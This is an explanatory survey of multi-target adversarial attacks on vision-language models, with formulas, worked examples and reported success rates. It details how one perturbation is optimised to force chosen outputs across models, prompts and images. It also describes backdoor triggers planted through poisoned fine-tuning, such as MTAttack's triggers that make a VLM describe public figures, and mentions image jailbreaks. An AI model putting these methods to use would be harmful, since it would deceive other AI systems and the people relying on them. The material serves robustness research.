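# Multi-target adversarial attacks on vision-language models

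## What makes an adversarial attack multi-target

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a small, deliberate change to the model's input that makes the output wrong. With images, the change is usually a pattern of noise added to the pixels, often too faint for a person to notice. A multi-target adversarial attack uses one such pattern to meet several demands at once, such as fooling several models, working with any question that accompanies the image, or producing different wrong answers for different images. Early work dealt with image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of categories. Much of the recent work deals with vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text. Many papers call them multimodal large language models.

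"Multi-target" refers to at least six attack setups, and a result for one may not hold for another. All of them extend the ordinary single-goal attack and depend on how a VLM turns pixels into text.

### How a vision-language model processes an image

Suppose a user gives Gemma 3, an open VLM from Google, a photograph of a street crossing with a stop sign, a cyclist and a parked van. The photograph is 896 pixels on each side. The model's vision encoder first turns it into vectors (lists of numbers). As *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes, the encoder cuts the picture into squares of 14 by 14 pixels. This gives a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 patches, each with its own vector. Averaging over neighbouring patches reduces these to 256 vectors. A projector converts them into the format of the language model, which receives them alongside the user's question.

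Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook, finds the same three-part division across modern VLMs: a visual encoder, a language model and some mechanism that connects them. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, put the whole path into one formula, here slightly simplified:

$$p(a \mid x, q) = f\big(a \mid [\,P(E(x));\ \mathrm{emb}(q)\,]\big)$$

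The image is x, the question q and the answer a. E is the vision encoder, P the projector and f the language model. An embedding is the vector a model uses to represent an image or a text, and emb(q) denotes the embeddings of the question's words. The square brackets join the image vectors and word vectors into one sequence, which the language model processes as if it were all text.

In Lee and colleagues' system, the encoder has about 400 million parameters, the projector 50 million and the language model 743 billion. Yet the encoder and projector, small as they are, seem to determine most of what the system recognizes in a picture. On a photograph of a dog on grass, a linear classifier using only the projector's output separated object from background with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language model's 78 layers raised that score by at most 0.03. This is only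 one system, and its language model had no vision training of its own, but the result suggests why many attacks concentrate on the encoder.

Many encoders come from CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), or from models with similar training. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that share an embedding space, and OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned images from the internet. *Fine-Grained Classification* (2025) summarizes the training. A batch of N images and their N captions can form N² pairings, of which N are correct. Training raises the cosine similarity of the correct pairs and lowers it for the other N² − N. (Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles.) After training, the street photograph lies closer to "a cyclist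 at a crossing" than to "a bowl of soup". This helps an attacker, because the encoder represents an image's meaning as a position that small changes to the pixels can shift.

LLaVA, an early open VLM from *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), connected a pretrained CLIP encoder to a language model with a single trainable matrix. *MS-Resampler* (2026) describes CLIP and its relatives as standard components of later VLMs, though developers sometimes train the encoder further. Qwen2.5-VL's developers started its encoder with CLIP-style training and then trained all the model's parts together, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026). Other kinds of encoders are also available. The 70 that Yang, Tang and colleagues compared in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) include families trained on images alone or trained to reconstruct pictures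 accurately.

### The basic vocabulary

The attacker adds a perturbation, written δ, to the image x, and the model receives x + δ. A perturbation budget ε limits the change. The usual limit is

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

which means that no colour value of any pixel may move by more than ε. A common budget is 16/255, or 16 steps on the ordinary scale from 0 to 255. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey, list other ways to measure the change, such as the number of altered values or their combined size.

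An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. For the street photograph, "a snowy mountain" and "a plate of pasta" would both count. A targeted attack must produce one particular answer or meaning, called the target output, such as "an ambulance in a field". In Jain and colleagues' notation, the untargeted attacker maximises the loss (a number that measures mismatch) between the model's output and the true answer, while the targeted attacker minimises the loss between the output and the target.

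Targeted attacks are much harder than untargeted ones. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked four open VLMs with a perturbation budget of 0.05 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale (about 13/255), and a separate language model judged the resulting descriptions. Untargeted attacks succeeded at least 93% of the time on every model. Targeted attacks, with a randomly chosen image as the goal, succeeded 41% of the time on Granite-Vision, 26% on FastVLM, 9% on Qwen2.5-VL and 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. Doubling the budget raised the targeted success rate to 47% on Granite-Vision and 21% on Qwen2.5-VL but left it at 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. A reported success rate for a multi-target attack should therefore come with a note on whether its demands are targeted.

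Attackers also differ in what they know. White-box attackers have the attacked model's weights and can compute gradients, which give the effect of each pixel on the loss. Black-box attackers have neither, but they can send the model many trial images and learn from its answers. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (2025) avoids this method because it requires so many queries, and uses the other common one. The attacker optimises δ on a surrogate, a public model with open weights, and then tries the finished image on the attacked model. An attack is said to transfer if it succeeds on a model that wasn't used in the optimisation. Of the 65 works whose experiments Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 assume black-box access, 16 assume white-box access, and the rest assume partial access or test several levels.

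### One step of projected gradient descent

Most white-box attacks, and the surrogate stage of most transfer attacks, find δ by projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker starts with no perturbation, or a very small one, and repeats one update:

$$\delta_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta_k - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta\, \ell)\big)$$

Here ℓ is the loss, ∇ its gradient and α the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction, positive or negative, of each gradient entry. The clip is the "projection", which moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge of that range.

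One pixel in the van might have a red value of 120, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. The attacker runs the image through the model, computes the loss against the target output, and then computes the gradient of that loss with respect to each colour value. If the gradient for this red value is positive, more red would increase the loss, so the update lowers the value to 118. If the gradient stays positive, the value reaches 112 after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 110, which is outside the budget, so clipping returns it to 112. Each step updates all of the photograph's colour values, about 2.4 million of them, in the same way. Each change is slight, but together they move the output towards the target.

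The attacker can compute the loss at different points in the model. Zini and colleagues run the procedure through the vision encoder only, and their loss is the squared distance between the embeddings of the altered image and a target image. In the models they attacked, the encoder holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters, so each step takes much less computation than one through the whole VLM. However, the attacker controls only what the picture appears to show, not the wording of the answer. To force an exact sentence, the attacker normally computes the loss at the language model's output.

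### One formula for several demands

Suppose now that the attacker has several models m, several images $x_i$ and several prompts p (the texts that accompany the images). For each combination there is a target output t(m,i,p). The general objective is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \sum_{m,\,i,\,p} w_{m,i,p}\ \ell\big(f_m(x_i + \delta,\, p),\ t(m,i,p)\big)$$

In words, the attacker looks for the one perturbation within the budget that brings the models' answers closest, in total, to the answers the attacker wants. The weight w sets how much each demand counts. When the target is a sentence, ℓ is usually cross-entropy, which adds up the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each successive word of the target. It is zero when the model is certain to produce that exact sentence.

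With one model, one image and one prompt, the sum has a single term and the formula becomes the ordinary targeted attack. PGD also works unchanged on longer sums, because the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients. But the terms all depend on the same pixels. Suppose three demands have equal weights, and their gradients for our red value are +3, −1 and −1. The total is +1, so the update lowers the value, which helps the first demand but harms the other two. This is an example of gradient conflict.

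### The arrangements that go by the name

*Many models, one target output.* The target t is the same for every model m. For example, an attacker who wants three VLMs to describe the street crossing as "an empty beach" adds up their losses. This is an ensemble attack, usually used for transfer, because a perturbation that works on several surrogates may also work on a model outside the set. *VisInject* (2026) uses two, three or four surrogates with a single target phrase.

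Some attacks seek one target output across many prompts or images. The prompt may change from "Describe this picture" to "Is it safe to cross?" while the attacker wants the same sentence back each time. *VisInject* also covers this case by averaging the loss over different phrasings of the user's question. In other attacks the image changes. The attacker adds the pattern made for the street crossing to photos of a kitchen and a football match, and wants the model to describe both as an empty beach. A perturbation that also works on images outside the set used to make it is called a universal perturbation. The summed loss only approximates this goal, because the attacker optimises over a sample of images and hopes the result holds for the rest. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) requires one perturbation to steer arbitrary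 images to one target on commercial models whose weights the attacker does not have.

*Many images, different outputs.* Here t depends on i. The same δ should yield "turn left" for the street crossing, "stop" for a roundabout and "slow down" for a motorway. *Multi-attacks* (Fort, 2023) set up this problem for image classifiers, with a fixed list of images and an arbitrary target category for each. In *Semantic Router* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a many-to-many perturbation has a target for each kind of image rather than each individual image, so any crossing, including one absent from the optimisation, should produce "turn left". This matters for an attacker on the road, who cannot know in advance exactly which frames a car's camera will record.

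*One image gets a different answer from each model.* Here t depends on m. In *Multi-Targeted Adversarial Example in Evasion Attack on Deep Neural Network*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2018) give the example of an altered road sign that model A classifies as a stop sign and model B as a left turn, while a person would take it for a right turn. They reported 100% success, but they tested classifiers rather than VLMs, and used MNIST, a dataset of small handwritten digits. The perturbation has to exploit differences between the models, whereas an ensemble attack, which looks almost the same on paper, exploits what they have in common.

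An attack may target several tasks at once, with prompts that ask for different kinds of answer, such as a caption, a yes or no, or the position of a cyclist. To deceive consistently, the attacker then needs several target texts, such as "an empty road", "yes, it is safe to cross" and "there is no cyclist". Some papers avoid this by using one target text for every task. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses "I am sorry", chosen to avoid answers that are frequent anyway. *LAMP* (2026) deals with tasks that involve several images together. In its scenario, the attacker posts altered pictures on social media and can't control which other pictures a model will receive with them, how many, or in what order.

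In work on classifiers, "multi-target" commonly means that one trained network can aim at any target category. Han, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Once a MAN*, trained a network G that takes an image and a target category and produces the altered image in a single pass. Earlier networks of this type could each aim at only one category, so a classifier with 1,000 categories would have required 1,000 networks. In the notation of *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the perturbation is δ = G(x, t), and the attacker minimises the loss over the weights of G rather than over δ directly. Given the street photograph, G returns one δ for "ambulance" and a different δ for "beach". Each δ may have only one demand to meet, and the targets compete over the network's shared weights instead of within a single perturbation.

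That competition measurably weakens transfer. In *Dual-Flow*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) attribute the weak transfer of earlier multi-target networks to the limited capacity of a single generator. In their tests with one surrogate classifier, an older method called CGNC averaged 70.0% success on unseen classifiers when each network served one target, and 52.8% when one network served them all. Their own method dropped less, from 76.8% to 74.0%.

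*AnyAttack* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) brought the idea to VLMs. Its network receives the CLIP embedding of a target image instead of a category, so the attacker is not limited to a list of labels. During pre-training, the network never receives the picture that will carry the noise. The researchers add the same noise to several unrelated pictures and train the network until the encoder places each result close to the target image. The noise for "beach" therefore has to work on the street crossing and on other photographs too, so this setup is partly a case of many images with one target output.

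*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) introduced a test called MultiTargeted, which is not multi-target in the sense used here, despite its name. It attacks one classifier by trying each wrong category as a target, such as "beach" or "ambulance" for the street photograph. Reaching any one of these targets is enough, so no perturbation has to reach several.

### Backdoors with several targets

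In the attacks described so far, the attacker changes only the input, and the model's weights stay fixed. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds altered examples to the training data so that the trained model behaves normally unless an image contains a certain pattern, called the trigger.

*MTAttack*, by Wang, Pang and colleagues, plants several triggers in a VLM during a single round of fine-tuning. When the first faint pattern is added to the street photograph, the model describes Joe Biden at a veterans' memorial. With the second, it describes Elon Musk in a Tesla factory. The method closely resembles an input attack, since it also optimises the patterns on a vision encoder and limits them with a budget ε. But an input attack has to move the image to a place that the model already associates with the target output, whereas a trigger only has to move it somewhere distinctive, away from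 clean images and from the other triggers. The poisoned training then attaches the target text to that place.

The typical failure also differs. When Wang and colleagues used an older method, ReFool, to plant four triggers in the VLM MiniGPT-v2, only 25% of the test images on one dataset produced the right target, while 61% produced a target that belonged to another trigger. With their own method, 99% produced the right target and 0.2% produced another trigger's target. These results come from a model that the attacker helped train, so they don't show what a perturbation can do to a model the attacker hasn't altered.

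### Average success and joint success

The general objective adds losses together, so a perturbation can achieve a low total without meeting every demand, and an attacker may need all of them met. Suppose three models each return their most probable answer, and the attacker wants "an empty beach" from all of them. One perturbation gives that answer a probability of 90%, 90% and 20%. Another gives it 52% on each model. The cross-entropy losses add up to about 1.82 for the first and 1.96 for the second, so minimising the total favours the first, although only the second is certain to succeed on all three models.

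Fort ran into this with classifiers when attacking 1,024 images together. The optimiser could concentrate on the easier images and keep improving ones that already had the desired category while others still failed. After 200 steps, the attack succeeded on every image in batches of up to about 160. In larger batches, it succeeded on more images in total but failed on some. An attacker who needs to succeed on every image can give more weight to those that lag behind, or minimise the largest single loss instead of the sum.

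A published average success rate doesn't determine how often a perturbation meets all its demands at once. If a perturbation meets each of five demands on 90% of photographs, its average success rate is 90%. Its joint success rate, the share of photographs on which it meets all five, could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. It would be 59% if the failures were independent.

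## Theory: when one perturbation can serve several goals

One perturbation can meet several goals only if such a perturbation exists and the attacker's optimiser can find it. Gradient conflict makes the search harder. A counting argument by Fort and a geometric bound by Li and colleagues concern whether the perturbation exists.

### Gradients that conflict

Take a perturbation with only two colour values, and two goals whose losses have the gradients

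$$g_1 = (4,\,0), \qquad g_2 = (-1,\,1).$$

Raising the first colour value increases the first loss and reduces the second, so the two goals require opposite changes to it. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a paper on training one network for several tasks, defines two gradients as conflicting when their cosine similarity is negative. In this example the similarity is −0.71, which corresponds to an angle of 135 degrees.

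Suppose the attacker combines the gradients into one vector d and takes a small step of size α against it. To first order (treating each loss as linear over the step), loss i changes by −α(gᵢ · d). If d is the average of the two gradients, (1.5, 0.5), then g₁ · d = 6 and g₂ · d = −1, so the first loss falls by 6α and the second rises by α. The summed loss still falls by 5α, so the optimiser is correctly minimising its objective even though it moves away from the second goal.

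Yu and colleagues' remedy, PCGrad (short for "projecting conflicting gradients"), removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\, g_2 = (4,0) + 2\,(-1,1) = (2,2)$$

$$g_2' = g_2 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|^2}\, g_1 = (-1,1) + \tfrac14\,(4,0) = (0,1)$$

The sum is (2, 3). Another remedy is the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted to large networks. It considers every weighted average of the gradients and picks the shortest. For two gradients, the weight on the first is

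$$w = \frac{(g_2 - g_1)\cdot g_2}{\|g_1 - g_2\|^2} = \frac{6}{26} \approx 0.23,$$

cut off at 0 or 1 if it falls outside that range. The result is 0.23 g₁ + 0.77 g₂, or about (0.15, 0.77). This vector is perpendicular to the line that joins the two gradients, so it has the same positive product with both.

| Combined vector | First loss | Second loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average, (1.5, 0.5) | falls by 6α | rises by α |
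| PCGrad, (2, 3) | falls by 8α | falls by α |
| MGDA, (0.15, 0.77) | falls by 0.62α | falls by 0.62α |

The MGDA changes are small mainly because the vector is short, and a larger step size can make up for that.

PGD's usual update keeps only the sign of each entry. All three vectors have two positive entries, so they produce the same step, which lowers the first loss by 4α and leaves the second unchanged to first order. Neither remedy therefore guarantees progress on both goals when PGD uses sign steps.

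Conflicting gradients are not always harmful, either. Yu and colleagues point out that averaging them is still a sound way to reduce the total loss. They expect serious trouble only when one gradient is also much longer than the other, so that it dominates the average, and the losses curve sharply. A linear estimate then overstates the gain on the dominant goal and understates the damage to the other.

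### Pareto stationarity

At some points no small step helps every goal. If the gradients are (4, 0) and (−2, 0), any step that lowers one loss either raises the other or, at best, leaves both unchanged to first order. The general condition is that some set of weights, none negative and adding up to 1, makes the gradients cancel:

$$\sum_i w_i\, g_i = 0, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

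A point that satisfies this is Pareto stationary. In the example, the weights are 1/3 and 2/3. MGDA stops at such points because the shortest weighted average of the gradients is zero there. At any other point, its vector improves every goal, a result Sener and Koltun credit to Désidéri (2012). PCGrad also stops in this example, because each projection removes the whole gradient. According to *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, and its convergence guarantee covers only two tasks.

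A perturbation is Pareto optimal if no other does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. Pareto optimality implies stationarity, but not the reverse. The survey *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* (2024) explains that methods like MGDA guarantee only a stationary point for neural networks, whose losses are not convex (bowl-shaped). An attack that stalls may therefore have missed a perturbation that meets every goal. Even a Pareto optimal perturbation can meet one goal perfectly and fail another completely.

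The large number of pixels in an image helps the attacker. The gradients can cancel only if they are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted combination of them, with weights not all zero, equals zero. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 colour values, and a hundred gradients in a space that large will normally be independent. Some small step then lowers all hundred losses, however many pairs of gradients conflict, though it may lower each one very little. The budget can also rule out this step, because a colour value that has reached its limit can move only inwards, and the step may require moving it outwards.

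### The remedies applied to images

PCGrad and MGDA were developed for training network weights. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2023) applied them to pixels. A single perturbation with a budget of 8/255 had to fool four image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The attack was untargeted, but the classifiers had been trained to resist attacks.

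| Method | Joint success | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 28.2% | 48.3% |
| PCGrad | 28.3% | 48.3% |
| MGDA | 25.2% | 44.8% |
| CAGrad | 30.2% | 48.3% |
| Min-max | 35.8% | 51.6% |
| Bui and colleagues' method | 38.0% | 51.1% |

MGDA did worse than equal weights because the shortest weighted average tends to put more weight on shorter gradients, as in the worked example, where the shorter one received 77%. In this experiment, EfficientNet's gradients had an average length of 0.98, against 4.3 to 7.4 for the other classifiers, and it received 53% of the weight. The attack fooled EfficientNet 56% of the time and GoogLeNet 37%. When Bui and colleagues used four networks of the same design instead, the gradients had similar lengths, and MGDA's joint success rate was 32.5%, against 28.2% for equal weights.

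The two most successful methods both give more weight to goals that lag behind. Min-max, from *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019), concentrates on the largest loss, while Bui and colleagues reduce the weight of classifiers the perturbation already fools. Since PCGrad barely changed the result, conflict between goals may have mattered less here than effort wasted on goals already met. The sign steps in these attacks could also have hidden some of PCGrad's benefit.

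Conflict was easier to see in an attack on a robot. *DRIFT* (Tae and Lee, 2026) optimised a small sticker in the view of a robot's wrist camera. The robot's model turns images and instructions into movements through ten successive refinements, and the attacker can try to disrupt any number of them. The gradients for the first and last refinements had a cosine of about −0.35, so these two goals conflicted. Tae and Lee also divided the length of the summed gradient by the sum of the separate lengths. This ratio fell from 1.00 for one refinement to 0.45 for all ten, but it doesn't establish conflict on its own, because ten equally long gradients at right angles to one another would give 0.32.

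With all ten refinements as goals, PCGrad raised the attack's success rate from 14.9% to 30.9%, still far below the 99.8% achieved by attacking the first refinement alone. Cancellation may not explain the whole gap. With three refinements, the ratio was still 0.94, but average success had already dropped to 77.5%. Tae and Lee could drop goals because disrupting one refinement was enough to make the robot fail, but an attacker who needs a different answer from each of several images can't do this.

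Another approach is to choose compatible goals from the start. In *Architecture-Agnostic Feature Synergy for Universal Defense Against Heterogeneous Generative Threats*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) use perturbations to protect face photographs from editing by different kinds of image generator. They argue that the generators' gradients are nearly at right angles in pixel space and therefore interfere destructively. By Yu and colleagues' definition, however, gradients at right angles do not conflict, and a step against their sum helps both goals to first order.

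Sharing one perturbation among several goals weakens the attack on each. If K goals have unrelated gradients of similar size, a sign step based on their sum gives each goal about 1/√K of the gain it would get from its own step, or a tenth for 100 goals. To align the pixel gradients, Zhang, Gao and colleagues choose one target image and push each model's internal features towards those the model produces for that image. This suits attacks meant to convey the same false meaning to several models, but it can't produce different outputs for different images.

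### Fort's counting argument

Fort explains the existence of multi-attacks on classifiers by counting. Suppose that each image has N regions around it, within a certain distance, and that in each region the classifier confidently gives one of C classes. A random perturbation that reaches such a region for an image has a 1/C chance of producing the class the attacker assigned to it. If the regions around different images are unrelated, the chance of producing the right class for all n images is (1/C)ⁿ. Trying N such perturbations should give at least one success, on average, if N(1/C)ⁿ ≥ 1. The largest number of images is therefore about

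$$n_{\max} \approx \frac{\log N}{\log C}.$$

For 100 images and 1,000 classes, N must be 1,000¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰⁰. Fort attacked more than 100 images with one perturbation and used the formula to infer an enormous number of regions around each image. Nobody counted the regions independently, so the experiments don't test the formula.

The assumption that the regions are unrelated fails for nearly identical images. Fort made 64 versions of one picture by adding faint noise and found that a single perturbation could not make the classifier assign them to 64 random classes. The versions behaved like separate images only when the noise was so strong that the classifier no longer recognised the original.

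The formula also doesn't give a true maximum, because it allows one trial per region, while the regions around different images can overlap in far more combinations. For example, if a two-class classifier's score is linear near each image, each image has two regions separated by a flat boundary, and the formula gives a maximum of one image. But if the gradients at the images are linearly independent, a large enough perturbation can produce any assignment of classes for as many images as there are colour values. A successful attack on 100 images therefore doesn't prove that each has 10³⁰⁰ regions around it. Fort calls the argument a "simple toy theory" and asks for more rigorous work.

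For a VLM that must produce exact sentences, C would be the number of possible answers. Ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10⁴⁰ sequences, so if N is still 10³⁰⁰, the formula would give a maximum of seven images. This is only a rough illustration, since most of those sequences are nonsense that a language model would hardly ever produce.

### The expansion bound

Near-copies are hard to separate because there is a limit to how far an encoder can stretch a small difference between images. Li and colleagues turn this into a condition for attacks that need different outputs from different images. It uses the Lipschitz constant L of the vision encoder E, which is the smallest number for which

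$$\|E(a) - E(b)\| \le L\, \|a - b\|$$

holds for every pair of images a and b. If L is 3, two embeddings can be at most three times as far apart as the images themselves. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, give an equivalent definition for smooth functions: L is the greatest factor by which the function stretches a tiny change in its input, anywhere in the region under study.

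Li and colleagues assume that every target output has at least one "proxy target embedding", an encoder output that makes the language model produce the target text. Call these embeddings zᵢ and zⱼ for two images xᵢ and xⱼ. The attack must send xᵢ + δ to zᵢ and xⱼ + δ to zⱼ. Both images receive the same δ, so it cancels when we subtract one altered image from the other:

$$\|z_i - z_j\| = \|E(x_i+\delta) - E(x_j+\delta)\| \le L\,\|x_i - x_j\|.$$

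Dividing by the distance between the images gives what Li and colleagues call the required expansion ratio:

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\|z_i - z_j\|}{\|x_i - x_j\|} \le L.$$

If the ratio exceeds L for even one pair, no perturbation can reach both target embeddings, however large its budget. Suppose two dashboard-camera frames are 10 units apart and their target embeddings are 50 apart, so the ratio is 5. If L is 3, the encoder can map the perturbed frames to embeddings at most 30 units apart, and the attack fails. With the same targets, frames 1 unit apart would have a ratio of 50.

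Li and colleagues derive the bound using a linear approximation of the encoder, but the derivation above doesn't need one. The derivation also holds when pixels are clipped to their valid range, because clipping never increases the distance between two images.

The bound is much weaker against a real attack, which can succeed with any embedding that produces the target text. The relevant distance is the shortest one between the two regions of suitable embeddings. In the dashboard example, the chosen points are 50 units apart, but if the regions come within 5 units of each other, the ratio falls to 0.5 and the bound no longer excludes the attack. If the regions for "turn left" and "stop" share a border, the distance is zero and the bound can't exclude any attack.

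The Lipschitz constant may also be too large to give a useful bound. CLIP-style encoders often use self-attention, which updates each patch's vector with information from the others. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs are unbounded. Pixel values are bounded, so a smooth encoder has a finite constant on real images, but it could be enormous.

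It is also hard to calculate. Known upper bounds for self-attention grow with the number of patches and the size of the input vectors, according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026). Yudin and colleagues criticise one bound as far too loose. It contains the factor N(N + 1), where N here is the number of patches. For the 4,096 patches of Gemma 3, that factor alone is about 16.8 million. A later bound grows only with the square root of N, which is 64 for Gemma 3. Yudin and colleagues get closer to the true value by accounting for how attention is distributed among the patches, but their result applies only near a given input and to one attention block at a time. Ruling out an attack would require a bound for the whole encoder that holds for every perturbation in the budget and is still below the required ratio.

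The attack may be impossible even when every pair satisfies the bound, because the bound applies to each pair separately, while the attacker needs one δ that works for all the images. Li and colleagues similarly distinguish the hardest pair from the capacity of a perturbation, meaning how many different mappings its limited number of pixels can encode.

### Dominant shift and semantic deflection

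Li and colleagues also propose a picture of how a successful perturbation works. They treat the photograph as a small addition to the perturbation, rather than the other way round, and approximate the encoder near δ:

$$E(x + \delta) \approx E(\delta) + J_\delta\, x.$$

J_δ is the Jacobian, the matrix of the encoder's rates of change at δ. The term E(δ) is the same for every photograph. Li and colleagues call it the dominant shift because it moves all the images from their usual embeddings to a distant area where, they suggest, the boundaries between outputs lie close together. The term J_δ x, the semantic deflection, depends on the photograph and moves images with different content in different directions.

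With two-dimensional embeddings, for example, the shift might move both a street crossing and a roundabout near (10, 0). The deflection then moves the crossing to (10, 1) and the roundabout to (10, −1). If the boundary between "turn left" and "stop" runs between those points, a small difference in content is enough to determine the answer.

The features of three VLMs fit this description, with altered images lying far from clean ones and forming tight groups by target. In LLaVA, an all-black image with the perturbation added lay at the centre of the altered images, as the shift term implies. The grouping is weaker evidence, since any attack that gets different answers from different images has to separate them somewhere in the model.

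The linear formula is a poor approximation at the scale that matters for the attack. Li and colleagues tested it by adding a photograph to the perturbation at increasing strength until the attack's loss dropped substantially. The formula's error was then 91% of the true feature vector's length for LLaVA, 85% for Qwen2.5-VL and 76% for InternVL3. The predicted and true vectors still pointed in broadly similar directions, with cosines between 0.53 and 0.72. These errors are consistent with Li and colleagues' description of their analysis as "qualitative in nature". The two effects help to explain how one perturbation can select among several answers, but the formula can't predict whether a particular set of images and targets will work.

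## Theory: why success on known models may not carry over to unknown ones

An attacker who optimises a perturbation on surrogate models can't tell during the optimisation whether it will transfer. This is a version of a well-studied problem in machine learning, where a network learns from a sample of photographs and must then work on photographs outside the sample. The theory of generalisation describes when the network will succeed. The same theory applies to attacks if we treat the perturbation as the network's weights and the surrogate models as the training photographs.

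### Surrogates as training data

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, set up the problem for a targeted attack on image classifiers. They imagine a whole population of models f, from which the attacker has T surrogates. For one image x and target t, there are two average losses:

$$L(\delta) = \mathbb{E}_f\,\ell\big(f(x+\delta),t\big), \qquad \hat L(\delta) = \frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ell\big(f_i(x+\delta),t\big).$$

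The attacker wants the perturbation δ* that minimises L, the loss over the population, but can only search for δ̂, which minimises the loss over the surrogates. An attack overfits when δ̂ works well on the surrogates but poorly on the population.

Their theorem assumes that the surrogates are independent draws from the population and that δ̂ approaches δ* as T grows. The distance between the two perturbations then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, and the excess loss, L(δ̂) − L(δ*), in proportion to 1/T.

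An example in which the attacker changes a single colour value by δ shows where these rates come from. Suppose surrogate i has the loss ½(δ − cᵢ)², which is lowest at δ = cᵢ, and the cᵢ vary around a population mean c with a standard deviation of 4. The change that minimises the expected loss over the population is c, but the attacker has only T surrogates and chooses the average of their cᵢ. This average typically misses c by 4/√T, which is 2 with four surrogates and 1 with sixteen. The excess loss is half the squared error, so it averages 2 with four surrogates and 0.5 with sixteen.

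In a real image, every colour value adds its own error. For cross-entropy loss, Liu and colleagues derive an excess loss of about D/(2T), where D is the number of colour values and T is the number of surrogates. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 colour values, so 64 surrogates would leave an excess loss of 1,176, whereas a classifier that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 categories has a loss of only 6.9. Reducing the excess to 1 would take about 75,000 surrogates. Attacks with far fewer surrogates do transfer, so the formula can't describe ensembles of realistic size.

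The budget may explain part of the discrepancy. If a colour value ends up at its limit whichever surrogates the attacker uses, it adds no error, so the effective number of dimensions is smaller than D. The derivation of D/(2T) also relies on an identity from maximum-likelihood statistics. This identity holds when the data come from the probability model being fitted, but no equivalent is guaranteed for a collection of neural networks. The 1/T rate doesn't depend on this identity.

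The theorem also does not establish how well δ* works. If no perturbation within the budget fools most of the population, adding surrogates only brings the attacker closer to a perturbation that fails. Gradient conflict can also prevent the attacker from finding δ̂. With a common optimiser, Liu and colleagues (2024) saw the averaged gradient shrink towards zero as they added surrogates.

### When models are not independent draws

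Liu and colleagues concede that their models violate the independence assumption, because all of them were trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They therefore treat the theorem as "a sign of convergence" rather than as an explanation of their measured success rates.

An ensemble can be much less useful when its surrogates are dependent. In the example with one colour value, suppose that the preferred changes of any two surrogates have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging over 64 surrogates then reduces the variance to 0.508 of its value for one surrogate, which is about what two independent surrogates would achieve. With 64 independent surrogates, the variance would fall to 0.016 of that value.

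This only hurts the attacker if the attacked model lacks the features that the surrogates share. If it learned from the same data, a perturbation that exploits those features may work on it too. Similarity to the attacked model can therefore matter more than variety. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, obtained strong transfer only from ensembles of the attacked VLM's close relatives. (A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.)

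Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, developed a theory that doesn't require independent surrogates. Their attack is untargeted, so δ* and δ̂ now maximise the two losses. They define the transferability error as L(δ*) − L(δ̂), which equals

$$[L(\delta^*)-\hat L(\delta^*)] + [\hat L(\delta^*)-\hat L(\hat\delta)] + [\hat L(\hat\delta)-L(\hat\delta)].$$

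The middle bracket can't be positive, because δ̂ has the highest loss on the surrogates. The error is therefore at most twice the largest gap between L and L̂ on any image. Yao and colleagues bound this gap and find that, with probability at least 1 − p,

$$L(\delta^*) - L(\hat\delta) \;\le\; 4R + \beta\sqrt{\frac{18\gamma}{T}\,\ln\frac{2^{2+1/\gamma}\,H_\alpha^{1/\alpha}}{p}}.$$

Here β is the largest possible loss, α is any number above 1, and γ = α/(α − 1). R measures complexity and H_α measures dependence.

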